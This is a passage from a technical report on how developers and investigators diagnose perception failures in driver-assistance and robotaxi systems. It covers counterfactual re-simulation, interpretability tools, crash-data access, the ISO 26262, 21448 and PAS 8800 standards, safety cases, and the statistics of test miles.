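Editing the images to change the light or the angle can introduce flaws that affect the network. A simple control is to run the image of the truck through the editing program without changing either. If the truck's score rises from 0.41 to 0.55, the program itself has made the truck easier to detect.

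Suppose that the control leaves the score unchanged and that the edited scenes give these scores at 60 metres:

| | Dusk | Midday |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at 30 degrees | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Truck facing along the lane | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Changing either the light or the angle alone raises the truck's score above the threshold, so both count as causes in the ordinary sense. But midday light adds 0.17 to the score when the truck is angled and only 0.03 when it is straight, so dusk mattered mainly because the truck stood at an angle. This became clear only with the fourth run, which combined both changes.

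With a threshold of 0.4, the software keeps its detection of the truck at 60 metres, and the car can stop. The developer then tries the same setting on 1,000 hours of ordinary driving, and false braking events rise from 2 to 30. The old threshold contributed to the crash, but the new one is probably not an acceptable fix.

Deleting the radar data changes nothing at 60 metres. The radar had registered an echo from the truck all along, but the software ignored it because there was no matching camera detection. Deleting the data would also have changed nothing if the radar had missed the truck, so a second test is needed. When the radar is allowed to act alone, the car brakes at 110 metres, but it also brakes for three overhead signs earlier on the same trip.

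When a re-run changes many things at once, as Uber's did with the Tempe data, it can show that the new version handles the old crash, but not which change was responsible.

### Does the explanation hold for other trucks?

Once people know that an angled truck caused a crash, the angle looks like an obvious weakness. They may also have found it by trying many things. Suppose the developer tests 20 changes, each with a 10% chance of lifting the score above 0.5 for reasons peculiar to this one scene. The chance that at least one of them seems to explain the crash is

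1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The developer should therefore test the angle explanation on trucks other than those that suggested it. These should be chosen by what the scene contains, not by whether the software failed. Suppose the fleet's recordings contain 60 angled trucks, of which the software misses 21 at 60 metres (35%), and 600 straight ones, of which it misses 12 (2%). This difference supports the explanation well, provided the two groups are otherwise similar. If most of the angled trucks appeared at dusk, the light could account for part of the difference.

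Of the 33 trucks the software missed, 21 were angled. If the developer had collected only the misses, this count could not have shown whether angled trucks were more likely to be missed, because that also depends on how common they were among the trucks the software detected.

Hindsight also affects judgements of visibility, because a reviewer who knows where the truck is will find it sooner in the video. One remedy is to mix the crash clip with uneventful ones and ask reviewers who don't know the outcome to mark the moment they first notice an obstacle.

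The developer can be nearly certain that the software removed a correctly placed candidate, because the log and the re-simulation agree. The evidence that the truck's angle lowered the score is also strong, because it comes from both the edited scene and other trucks. It is less certain that dusk contributed, because the only evidence comes from edited images. The developer is still only guessing that the training data contained too few angled trucks.

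Early accounts of real crashes can be wrong even about whether the software was driving. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first said that the driver assistance was engaged. The NTSB preliminarily found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Engadget, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). Tesla had given the same account in June. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, that October, the driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed his account, and that the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

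### Tools for finding out why the network failed

The tests on the truck show that its angle lowered the score, but not why the network handles angled trucks badly. Several tools can provide clues to the cause, and researchers have tested some of them on networks where they already knew the cause.

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a score. For the truck, it might highlight the one visible tail light, suggesting that the score depends on there being two. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a great deal. Plain gradient maps and a method called Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps changed little when the higher layers had random weights.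 A map from either of these two methods can trace the truck's outline neatly just because the image has edges there.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at revealing a cue to someone who did not already know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated cues that the network was not using.

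Influence estimates rank training examples by how much removing each one and retraining the model would change the truck's score. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to approximate these changes without retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones, which include most modern detectors.

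Actual retraining is slower and more convincing. The developer could train five networks with 300 extra pictures of angled trucks and five with 300 extra pictures of straight ones, each with a different random seed. If the seed alone makes the truck's score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.05 × √(2 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.03.

A difference of 0.10 would be good evidence that pictures of angled trucks help, while one of 0.02 could easily be chance.

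Other tools search for groups of inputs that a network handles badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups images that resemble each other and share a pattern of errors, then uses a model trained on images and text to describe each group, for example as "trucks at an angle". In 1,235 tests with a known weak group, Domino identified the group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. It still missed most of the groups, so it cannot show that a network has no weak groups.

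*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to diagnose failures of end-to-end planners. GPT-4o received video with the planner's detections, predictions and path drawn in. It first picked a category of cause and then wrote a description. These descriptions were closer in meaning to those of human experts than the ones it gave in response to a single direct question, with distances of 3.49 and 4.72 respectively.

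This measures agreement with experts, who can also be wrong. In the published example, the expert and both versions of the language model all blamed a slippery road. But a failure in this study is a *planned* path that comes too close to another road user, so a slippery road seems an unlikely cause. Ma and colleagues call this use of language models exploratory.

The diagnoses were still useful for repair. Ma and colleagues used them to decide what kind of training video to generate, and after retraining, the system corrected 62.5% of failures on a public dataset and 49.8% on a private one. On the public dataset, the average collision rate was 0.31% with unguided generated video and 0.19% with video guided by the diagnoses. These gains don't prove that the diagnoses were correct, because extra video of rainy streets may improve a planner whether or not rain caused the original failure.

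The tests of the other three tools are several years old, and newer versions may do better. But the AI agents that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 repaired fewer than half of the detectors with planted faults. For now, these tools are more useful for deciding what to test next than for establishing a cause.

### What can an outside investigator do?

A developer can repeat the crash with any change it chooses, but an outsider may struggle even to read the log. The NTSB needed Ford's technicians to extract and decrypt data from the two Fords, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB writes that without this help, investigators could not even have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

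The recovered data were incomplete. The software tracks several objects at once, but the module in Philadelphia saved data only on the vehicle directly ahead, and only for the last two seconds. The NTSB therefore could not determine when the Genesis had changed lanes, or whether it had hidden the stopped cars until the last moment. The published data also don't include discarded candidate detections from the camera, so nobody outside Ford can tell whether the network never detected the Elantra or a threshold removed the detection.

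Outsiders can still experiment on a similar car. The NTSB seated a test driver in another Mach-E, matched his posture to an image from the crashed car, and found that a phone could fool Ford's driver monitoring. An investigator could similarly put a dummy truck on a test track at 30 degrees, at noon and at dusk. If the test car runs the same software as the crashed one, this would show whether the car responds, but not which stage fails.

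Similar cases are also harder for outsiders to find. US manufacturers must report certain crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, accounts for about 85% of the reports from July 2021 to December 2025. The NTSB thinks crashes involving these systems are probably under-reported, so the counts are a poor way to compare manufacturers.

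No US rule requires cars to record what their driver assistance was doing. In 2024, NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not require them to record data on automation. In 2025, it dropped a plan to consider adding that requirement. According to the NTSB, the European Union requires new passenger cars to record the state of all their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

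In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also wants the cars to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, whether an attempt to switch it on was rejected, what alerts it gave, and any system faults. These records would show whether the system was engaged, which is the first question in many investigations. But the minimum list does not include detected objects, scores or images, and a missed truck might not register as a fault, so a car could meet these requirements without recording why it did not brake.

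### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

A regulator with legal powers can demand much more. NHTSA's July 2026 information request, part of its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, covers most of the steps above. It asks for:

- crash recorder files and logs of the messages between the car's control units
- video with and without the software's annotations, a recreation of the driver's display, and drawings of the planned path with the relevant road users
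- software versions, the alerts given, and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash
- the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the size of the datasets used to train and test the visibility monitor, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers it
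- the monitor's thresholds, and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses
- internal tests, simulations and messages, with records of who wrote each document and when it changed

For each crash, Tesla must also assess whether its "direct photon count" update would have improved detection, or explain why it cannot. This is a counterfactual test like those described above, but the company under investigation carries it out. NHTSA did not explicitly request the network's weights or a working copy of the software, so it may have to rely on Tesla's own re-simulations, which it can check against the logs and video. Tesla faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it fails to respond fully.

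### Two Teslas that stopped on the motorway

The public can see far less. On 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died. The highway patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, using the place, car model, month and a timestamp converted to local time. The report lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph.

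In a second crash, shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Model 3's driver also died. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Tesla blacked out the same three fields in both reports: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was one the system was meant to operate on.

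Nobody has published a cause for either stop. Electrek suspects false braking, but acknowledges another possible explanation, that a driver had a medical emergency and the system held the car in place. "Verified Engaged" does not necessarily mean the system was in control when the car stopped, because the reporting rule covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before a crash.

Tesla's records could probably show which explanation is right. False braking should appear as a braking command from the software, perhaps with a non-existent obstacle on the object list. If the driver had become unresponsive, the log might show a series of unanswered alerts before the car slowed. The second crash is little help in choosing between the explanations, because the fields that Tesla left visible fit both equally well.

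## What can safety analysis say about failures that come from learned weights?

Safety analysts try to find weaknesses before a crash by working out how a design could cause harm and what would prevent it. They developed most of their methods for brakes, airbags and hand-written software, where harm usually starts with a broken part or a mistake in the code. A neural network can miss a truck even when no part is broken and the code has no mistakes, so the older methods only partly apply to it.

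### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for electronics and software in cars, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour".

An analyst rates each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it is for people to avoid the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rating table in which the result depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, which has the strictest development rules. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

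Suppose a robotaxi's camera loses power as the car approaches a truck stopped across its lane. The crash could kill (S3), the situation is rare (say E2), and there is no driver to step in (C3), so the total is 8 and the level is B. For a car with driver assistance, an analyst who trusts the driver to brake might choose C1, which lowers the total to 6, or QM.

These ratings make sense for a power failure. But if the camera works and the network scores the truck too low, no part has failed, and an ASIL B rating does little to help the engineer decide what to change.

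Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how far the standard could apply to machine learning. The standard assumes that engineers can fully specify each component and check it against that specification, but a training set is always incomplete. About 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to a trained model, including a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. Others still applied, such as injecting faults, which for a network can mean changing weights at random.

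Salay and colleagues argued that the standard should accept partial specifications for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, not that car makers should avoid networks. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet can filter out some false detections. However, they recommended against end-to-end designs, because retraining can rearrange any internal structure an assessor has examined. Several developers have since adopted such designs.

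### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that turns such a limit into hazardous behaviour. For example, a network that gives low scores to trailers seen from the side always has this insufficiency, but the insufficiency becomes dangerous only when a trailer blocks the lane.

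The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as using driver assistance on a road it was not designed for. It excludes cybersecurity threats and faults that ISO 26262 already addresses.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same hazard differently. In their example, the perception system of a Level 2 car mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers the driver hands-off steering. Under ISO 26262, they rated the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, which gives only a QM (quality management) rating, and they set no safety requirement because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event required further assessment of the remaining risk because its severity and controllability ratings were both above zero.

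ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A truck across the lane at noon, for which the car brakes in every test | The same truck at dawn, which the car detects too late in tests |
| Unknown | A truck with an odd paint scheme that the car would handle, though nobody has checked | For Cruise before March 2023, presumably, an articulated bus whose rear section hides the front |

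The last example has to be a past one, because a scenario is no longer unknown once someone has described it. Developers address known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones by testing and by monitoring the fleet. They then have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable without knowing how many unknown hazardous scenarios are left.

### A stopped truck across the lane at dawn

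Suppose a robotaxi with cameras and radar drives at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a rural highway. It takes half a second to confirm an object and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs

0.5 × 25 + 25² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 57 metres

to stop. An analysis of the truck at dawn might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car keeps its speed towards an obstacle in its lane |
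| Functional insufficiencies | The network scores trailers seen from the side too low in dim light, and the software ignores stationary radar echoes that the camera does not confirm |
| Triggering conditions | A truck stopped across the lane, the sun still below the horizon, a trailer with little contrast |
| Measures | Train on more trailers at dawn; let an unconfirmed radar echo slow the car gently; limit the speed before sunrise |
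| Verification evidence | 300 approaches to stopped trucks at dawn, all with the truck on the object list by 57 metres |
| Residual risk | Up to one collision per 100 million km of dawn driving |

The residual risk is based on an assumed rate of one encounter with such a truck per million kilometres of dawn driving. With no misses in 300 independent approaches, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the car would have one collision per 100 million kilometres, compared with one per 5 million before the changes, when the miss rate was 20%.

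This is a large improvement, but if every collision with the truck killed someone, this scenario alone could still make the robotaxi more dangerous at dawn than a human driver. Human drivers travel hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatalities, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025). It would take about 3,000 clean approaches to bring the upper limit down to one collision per billion kilometres.

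Restricting speed also helps. At 17 metres per second (about 60 km/h), the car needs only 29 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time if the network detects the truck at half the distance. If the network still detects the truck too late, the car hits it at a lower speed. ISO 21448 leaves the developer to choose and defend an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing one, including that the system should be at least as safe as what it replaces and that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

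### Data, training and monitoring under ISO/PAS 8800

The instruction "train on more trailers at dawn" doesn't specify how many trailers, of what kinds, or who checks the labels. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both earlier standards to cover such questions. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard.

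It treats a dataset as something engineers have to specify, design, check and maintain. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it stresses a two-way link between each safety requirement and its data requirements. The requirement to detect the truck by 57 metres might lead to a requirement for pictures of 200 different trailers, seen from the side before sunrise. An auditor could trace one of these pictures to the safety requirement it serves, or start from the safety requirement and discover that the pictures are missing.

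For training, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the choice of network design and whether engineers can trust the software tools that build the model. After release, it calls for field monitoring and for a new approval whenever the developer modifies the AI system. If fleet recordings show trailers that received low scores, the developer should therefore assess the risk, and should not install a retrained network in the cars until it has passed the checks again. The monitoring can include software that flags unreliable output while the car is driving, though this software can raise false alarms.

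Numerical requirements are hard to derive. For the hands-off feature, Abbaspour and colleagues require the system to judge correctly whether it is on a permitted road at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. They also require a confidence score five times a second. If each score counts as one classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors rather than one. They offer the requirements as a proof of concept, but a developer who copied them would have two very different targets.

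ISO/PAS 8800 does not set such targets. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for the document to prescribe in detail how to reach an acceptably low risk, so it relies on an argument written for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components, when nobody has done so for Level 3 systems. In the dawn example, someone still has to justify why 99% detection is enough.

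ISO marked ISO PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered two projects for a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and Part 2 covers general requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, a separate technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been in preparation since June. ISO is also working on new editions of ISO 21448 and of the software part of ISO 26262.

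### Fault trees, failure modes and control loops

Abbaspour and colleagues list several methods for analysing AI components, including fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). These methods reveal different weaknesses when applied to the dawn truck case.

An analyst drawing a fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to combinations of causes. The car hits the truck if the brakes fail, if the planner makes a mistake, or if the truck is missing from the object list. In the original design, the truck is missing from the list whenever the camera misses it, because the software ignores stationary radar echoes that the camera doesn't confirm. With the new rule, the car keeps its full speed only if the radar misses the truck too. The analyst can see this advantage from the tree without understanding the weights, but can add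 little below "camera network misses truck" except guesses about the training data.

Failure mode and effects analysis runs forwards, from each part to the consequences of its failure. This is hopeless for millions of individual weights, because a single weight has no job of its own. Salay and colleagues point out that the faults of a network can be peculiar to machine learning, such as a bad training set, but the resulting failure is the same as in other software, a wrong output for some input. The analyst can therefore work through the outputs:

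| Output for the truck | Effect on the car | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No box | Keeps its speed | Radar echo in the lane |
| Box that comes and goes | Loses the track and brakes late | Count the interruptions |
| Box at 90 metres when the truck is at 60 | Brakes late | Compare with the radar distance |
| Box around the cab only | Steers around the cab and into the trailer | Look for solid echoes beside the box |

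The last row is easy to overlook in a fault tree that starts from a missing truck, because in that row the network has detected the truck. But nothing in the table indicates that dawn makes these outputs more likely.

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each action, including people outside the car, and considers how each action could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon. In the dawn truck example, the car might release the brakes when it loses track of the truck. The operations staff might allow the car to drive on the highway at dawn even though the tests covered only daylight.

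The analyst would also notice that the planner treats an empty object list as a clear road. One possible remedy is a rule that the car must always be able to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors have positively measured as free. This would protect against many missed objects besides trucks, but the car would have to drive more slowly in poor visibility. STPA does not estimate how often any of this happens, and it does not explain the low scores.

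### Can a network have a failure probability?

Analysts often attach a probability to each cause in a fault tree. For a part such as a brake valve, a supplier can test thousands of identical units and count how many fail per million hours, and that rate helps predict how the next valve will perform. Attaching a probability to a neural network's failures in the same way can be badly misleading.

Suppose that the camera network misses 1% of all stopped trucks. One stopped truck in 100 stands across the lane at dawn, and the network misses half of these but only 0.5% of the others:

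0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 1%.

The 1% figure is correct on average but fifty times too low for the truck at dawn. A network given the same images will produce nearly the same score every time, unlike a valve that may or may not fail. The randomness comes mainly from which scenes the car meets, so a failure probability is meaningful only for a stated mix of scenes. It also needs to be measured again after the network is retrained.

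Combining such probabilities makes the problem worse. If the developer adds a second network that also misses 1% of stopped trucks, a simple fault tree multiplies the two and gives 1 miss in 10,000. But if the second network finds dawn trucks just as hard, the chance that both miss is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.25%,

or 1 in 400, even if their errors are otherwise independent. If the two networks miss exactly the same trucks, the second one adds nothing.

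A miss rate for a narrow, well-described group of scenes is still useful. For example, the 1% limit from the 300 dawn approaches supports a decision about dawn driving much better than an average over all trucks would.

### One claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires one for the whole product. It focuses on what the argument must cover and doesn't set a pass mark for driving. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard mentions problems with neural networks, including deliberate attacks and output that can vary between runs, and requires rigorous justification for safety claims.

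AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for assuring the safety of learned components. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it builds this assurance into development and produces evidence at each stage from data collection to deployment. Its results can form the part of a UL 4600 safety case that covers the camera network.

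For the dawn truck, one claim might be that in at least 99% of dawn encounters, the network adds a truck stopped across the lane to the object list by the time the car is 57 metres away. The evidence is the 300 clean approaches, records showing that the training and test pictures came from different drives, and re-simulations of earlier misses.

Now suppose a reviewer discovers that all 300 approaches used the same two trailers. The 1% limit required independent approaches to trailers representative of those on the road. If the network consistently misses one trailer in five, perhaps because of colour or shape, the chance that two randomly chosen trailers both avoid the problem is

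0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

The developer could easily have obtained 300 clean results with a network that misses 20% of trailers, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. Testing 60 different trailers would almost certainly reveal a weakness that common, but there would be a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of missing a weakness that affects one trailer in 100. The developer would need about 300 different trailers to reduce that chance to 5%, which matches the confidence originally claimed.

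A reviewer can raise this objection because the written claim is specific. A general statement that the network "performs reliably at dawn" would be much harder to refute and would give a reviewer less reason to ask about trailers.

### A risk assessment for perception networks

Pavlitska and colleagues propose a more systematic way to find such claims. They combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, and apply both to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They describe how each limitation could cause harm by accident and how an attacker could exploit it.

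The combination is useful because the same weakness can affect both safety and security. A network that misses unfamiliar objects may fail by chance at dawn, or because someone deliberately put a strange object in the road. ISO 21448 alone would not cover the second case. The analysis also separates the two kinds of risk, since it found implausible outputs to be a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem.

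The proposal assumes a car at Level 3 or above with a camera-only perception module that is separate from planning. Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without crash data or a panel of experts, and call this their main limitation. They also apply ISO 26262's hazard analysis to networks that work as trained, which stretches the standard's idea of a malfunction.

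The dawn truck case would fall under poor generalisation, for which the safety goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". No finite set of tests can show that a network meets this goal. A developer would have to break it into narrower requirements, such as detecting a stopped trailer before sunrise from at least 57 metres away, and the method doesn't provide a way to find all of them.

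### Are planning failures more dangerous than missed hazards?

Popov and colleagues tried to calculate how much different errors contribute to accidents. Their model car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They estimated the transitions from recordings of human drivers on roads with speeds up to 80 km/h. When a hazard appears, the perception system may overlook it for a while, or the driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) may fail.

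In one study, perception overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000 and the driving policy worked perfectly whenever detection was prompt. After 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%. In another, perception was perfect and the policy failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour spent in situations that required braking. The probability was then 1.2%. Popov and colleagues describe this difference as two orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is about twelvefold. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy.

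This result depends heavily on what happens after a missed detection. The first study assumes that the car eventually detects every hazard, and always before an accident happens. At high speed between junctions, the model's average delay is only 0.8 seconds. Most hazards in the model are also mild, because any situation in which a human driver braked at 2 metres per second squared or more counts as one.

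The model implies that very few overlooked hazards lead to accidents. If the car met one hazard every ten minutes, which is probably far too low an estimate given the recordings, it would meet about 55,000 in 9,100 hours, and perception would overlook about 55 of them. The combined probability of a serious or minor accident was about 0.22%, so only about 1 in 25,000 overlooked hazards would lead to any accident. That rate may be reasonable when a car ahead slows slightly, but it is far too low for a truck across the lane. In the Williston crash, the log contained no detection of the truck.

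The two error rates also have different units. One is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate per hour, so comparing them can't show that perception matters less in general. Popov and colleagues consider a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 very optimistic.

The model is more convincing as a way to set priorities. With the same miss rate everywhere, misses during fast driving between junctions caused more serious accidents than misses at junctions, so a developer might improve perception between junctions first. Popov and colleagues think the model is most useful in early design, when engineers have to divide an allowable failure rate among subsystems. To cover the dawn truck, the model would need a separate kind of hazard that rarely resolves itself and that the car may never detect.

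### Is the analysis worth the effort?

Critics can fairly say that these methods mostly organise what engineers already suspect. Analysts would think to include the truck at dawn because people have died in similar crashes, but few would have thought of a bus whose front section disappears behind its rear. Managers and regulators may also take a thick file of tables as proof that a car is safe, even when the important entries, such as the QM rating and the 1% miss rate, are guesses.

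Defenders of safety analysis can reply that the main alternative is to learn from crashes, because a developer cannot drive enough test miles before release to establish a very low accident rate. Much of what went wrong in earlier crashes also came from design decisions that an analyst could have questioned without examining the learned weights. Uber's software discarded an object's history when its label changed, Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, and Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic.

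The defenders of safety analysis have the better case where it leads to a change in the car's design or use. It can identify known hazards, turn them into testable requirements, and justify a speed limit or a fallback such as slowing for an unconfirmed radar echo. The critics are right that no method here can produce a full list of triggering conditions, because nobody can list everything a car might meet.

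The analysis also cannot prove that the weights encode what people mean by a truck. A network could pass all 3,000 dawn approaches by responding to the reflective tape on the test trailers, and then miss a trailer whose tape is covered in mud. The 60 km/h limit would still help, because it gives the radar and the network another 28 metres to detect the trailer.

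## Can test miles and software repairs show that such failures are rare enough?

Test miles can show that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, but showing that deaths are rare takes hundreds of millions of miles. Each software repair also changes the system, so the miles before it were driven by a different version. Waymo ran into this problem in 2026, when its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall meant to stop them, although by the company's own figures they had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

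### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has r serious events per mile on average. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The factor of 3 in the earlier calculations for stopped trucks and false braking comes from this formula. A million miles without an event shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than 3 per million miles, though it may be much lower.

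Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research institute RAND, applied the formula to deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million. Its estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06, which raises it to about 283 million.

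If one death occurs during testing, the factor rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Even with no deaths in that many miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human average. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher.

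### Ten software versions and one record

The formula assumes that the software stays the same, but it rarely does for long. Suppose a developer drives 275 million miles without a death but uses ten software versions, each for 27.5 million miles. The upper limit for the current version alone is about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. But to count those miles, the developer needs an argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and those miles cannot show this. This is one reason developers write safety cases.

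Test miles also help predict future failures only if the conditions stay the same. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of taking passengers on surface streets. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director adds that collisions there are more severe because of the speed. A hundred million miles in city traffic provide very little evidence of how a car treats a lane closed with cones at 65 mph.

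Events may not be independent either. If three robotaxis running the same software meet the same road closure on the same night, they will probably all handle it correctly or all fail, so they provide little more evidence than one car would. The human average also includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and unlit country roads, so a robotaxi in a well-mapped city should beat it for reasons unrelated to its perception.

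### A thousand rare triggers

Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing failures as they turn up may not make a car safe enough if most of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare situations.

Suppose there are 1,000 different triggers, such as an articulated bus pulling out or a pickup towed backwards, and a car meets each of them once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets one of them every 10,000 miles. In 10 million miles, the chance of meeting a particular trigger at least once is

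1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%,

so the developer discovers about 632 of the 1,000 and has no idea that the other 368 exist. If engineers fix 100 of them, they remove a tenth of the risk, and the car still meets an unfixed trigger about every 11,000 miles. If they fix all 632, the distance rises to about 27,000 miles.

That is decent progress, but it depends on how rare each trigger is. If the same overall risk came from 100,000 triggers that each occur once in a billion miles, the car would still meet one every 10,000 miles, and 10 million miles would still produce about 1,000 failures. But nearly every failure would have a different trigger, so fixing them all would remove only 1% of the risk.

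A developer can get some idea of which case applies by counting how many of the fleet's last hundred failures resemble earlier ones. If most do, the list of causes is probably short and repairs should help a lot. If almost none do, most of the risk is still undiscovered.

This reasoning assumes that each fix covers one trigger. A repair can cover several if it addresses something they share. When Uber's software stopped discarding an object's history after a label change, the benefit extended beyond people pushing bicycles. A rule that slows the car for any unconfirmed obstacle also covers triggers nobody has seen yet, but it causes more false braking.

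### Testing the rare situations on purpose

In scenario testing, developers recreate a situation such as a closed lane on a track or in a simulator and vary it, rather than waiting for it to appear on the road. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once per 1,000 miles. If it handles 3,000 varied closures in a simulator without entering any, the upper limit on its rate of wrong entries is 0.1% per closure, or one per million freeway miles. Meeting 3,000 closures on the road would take 3 million miles, and the result would be in doubt if the software changed in the meantime.

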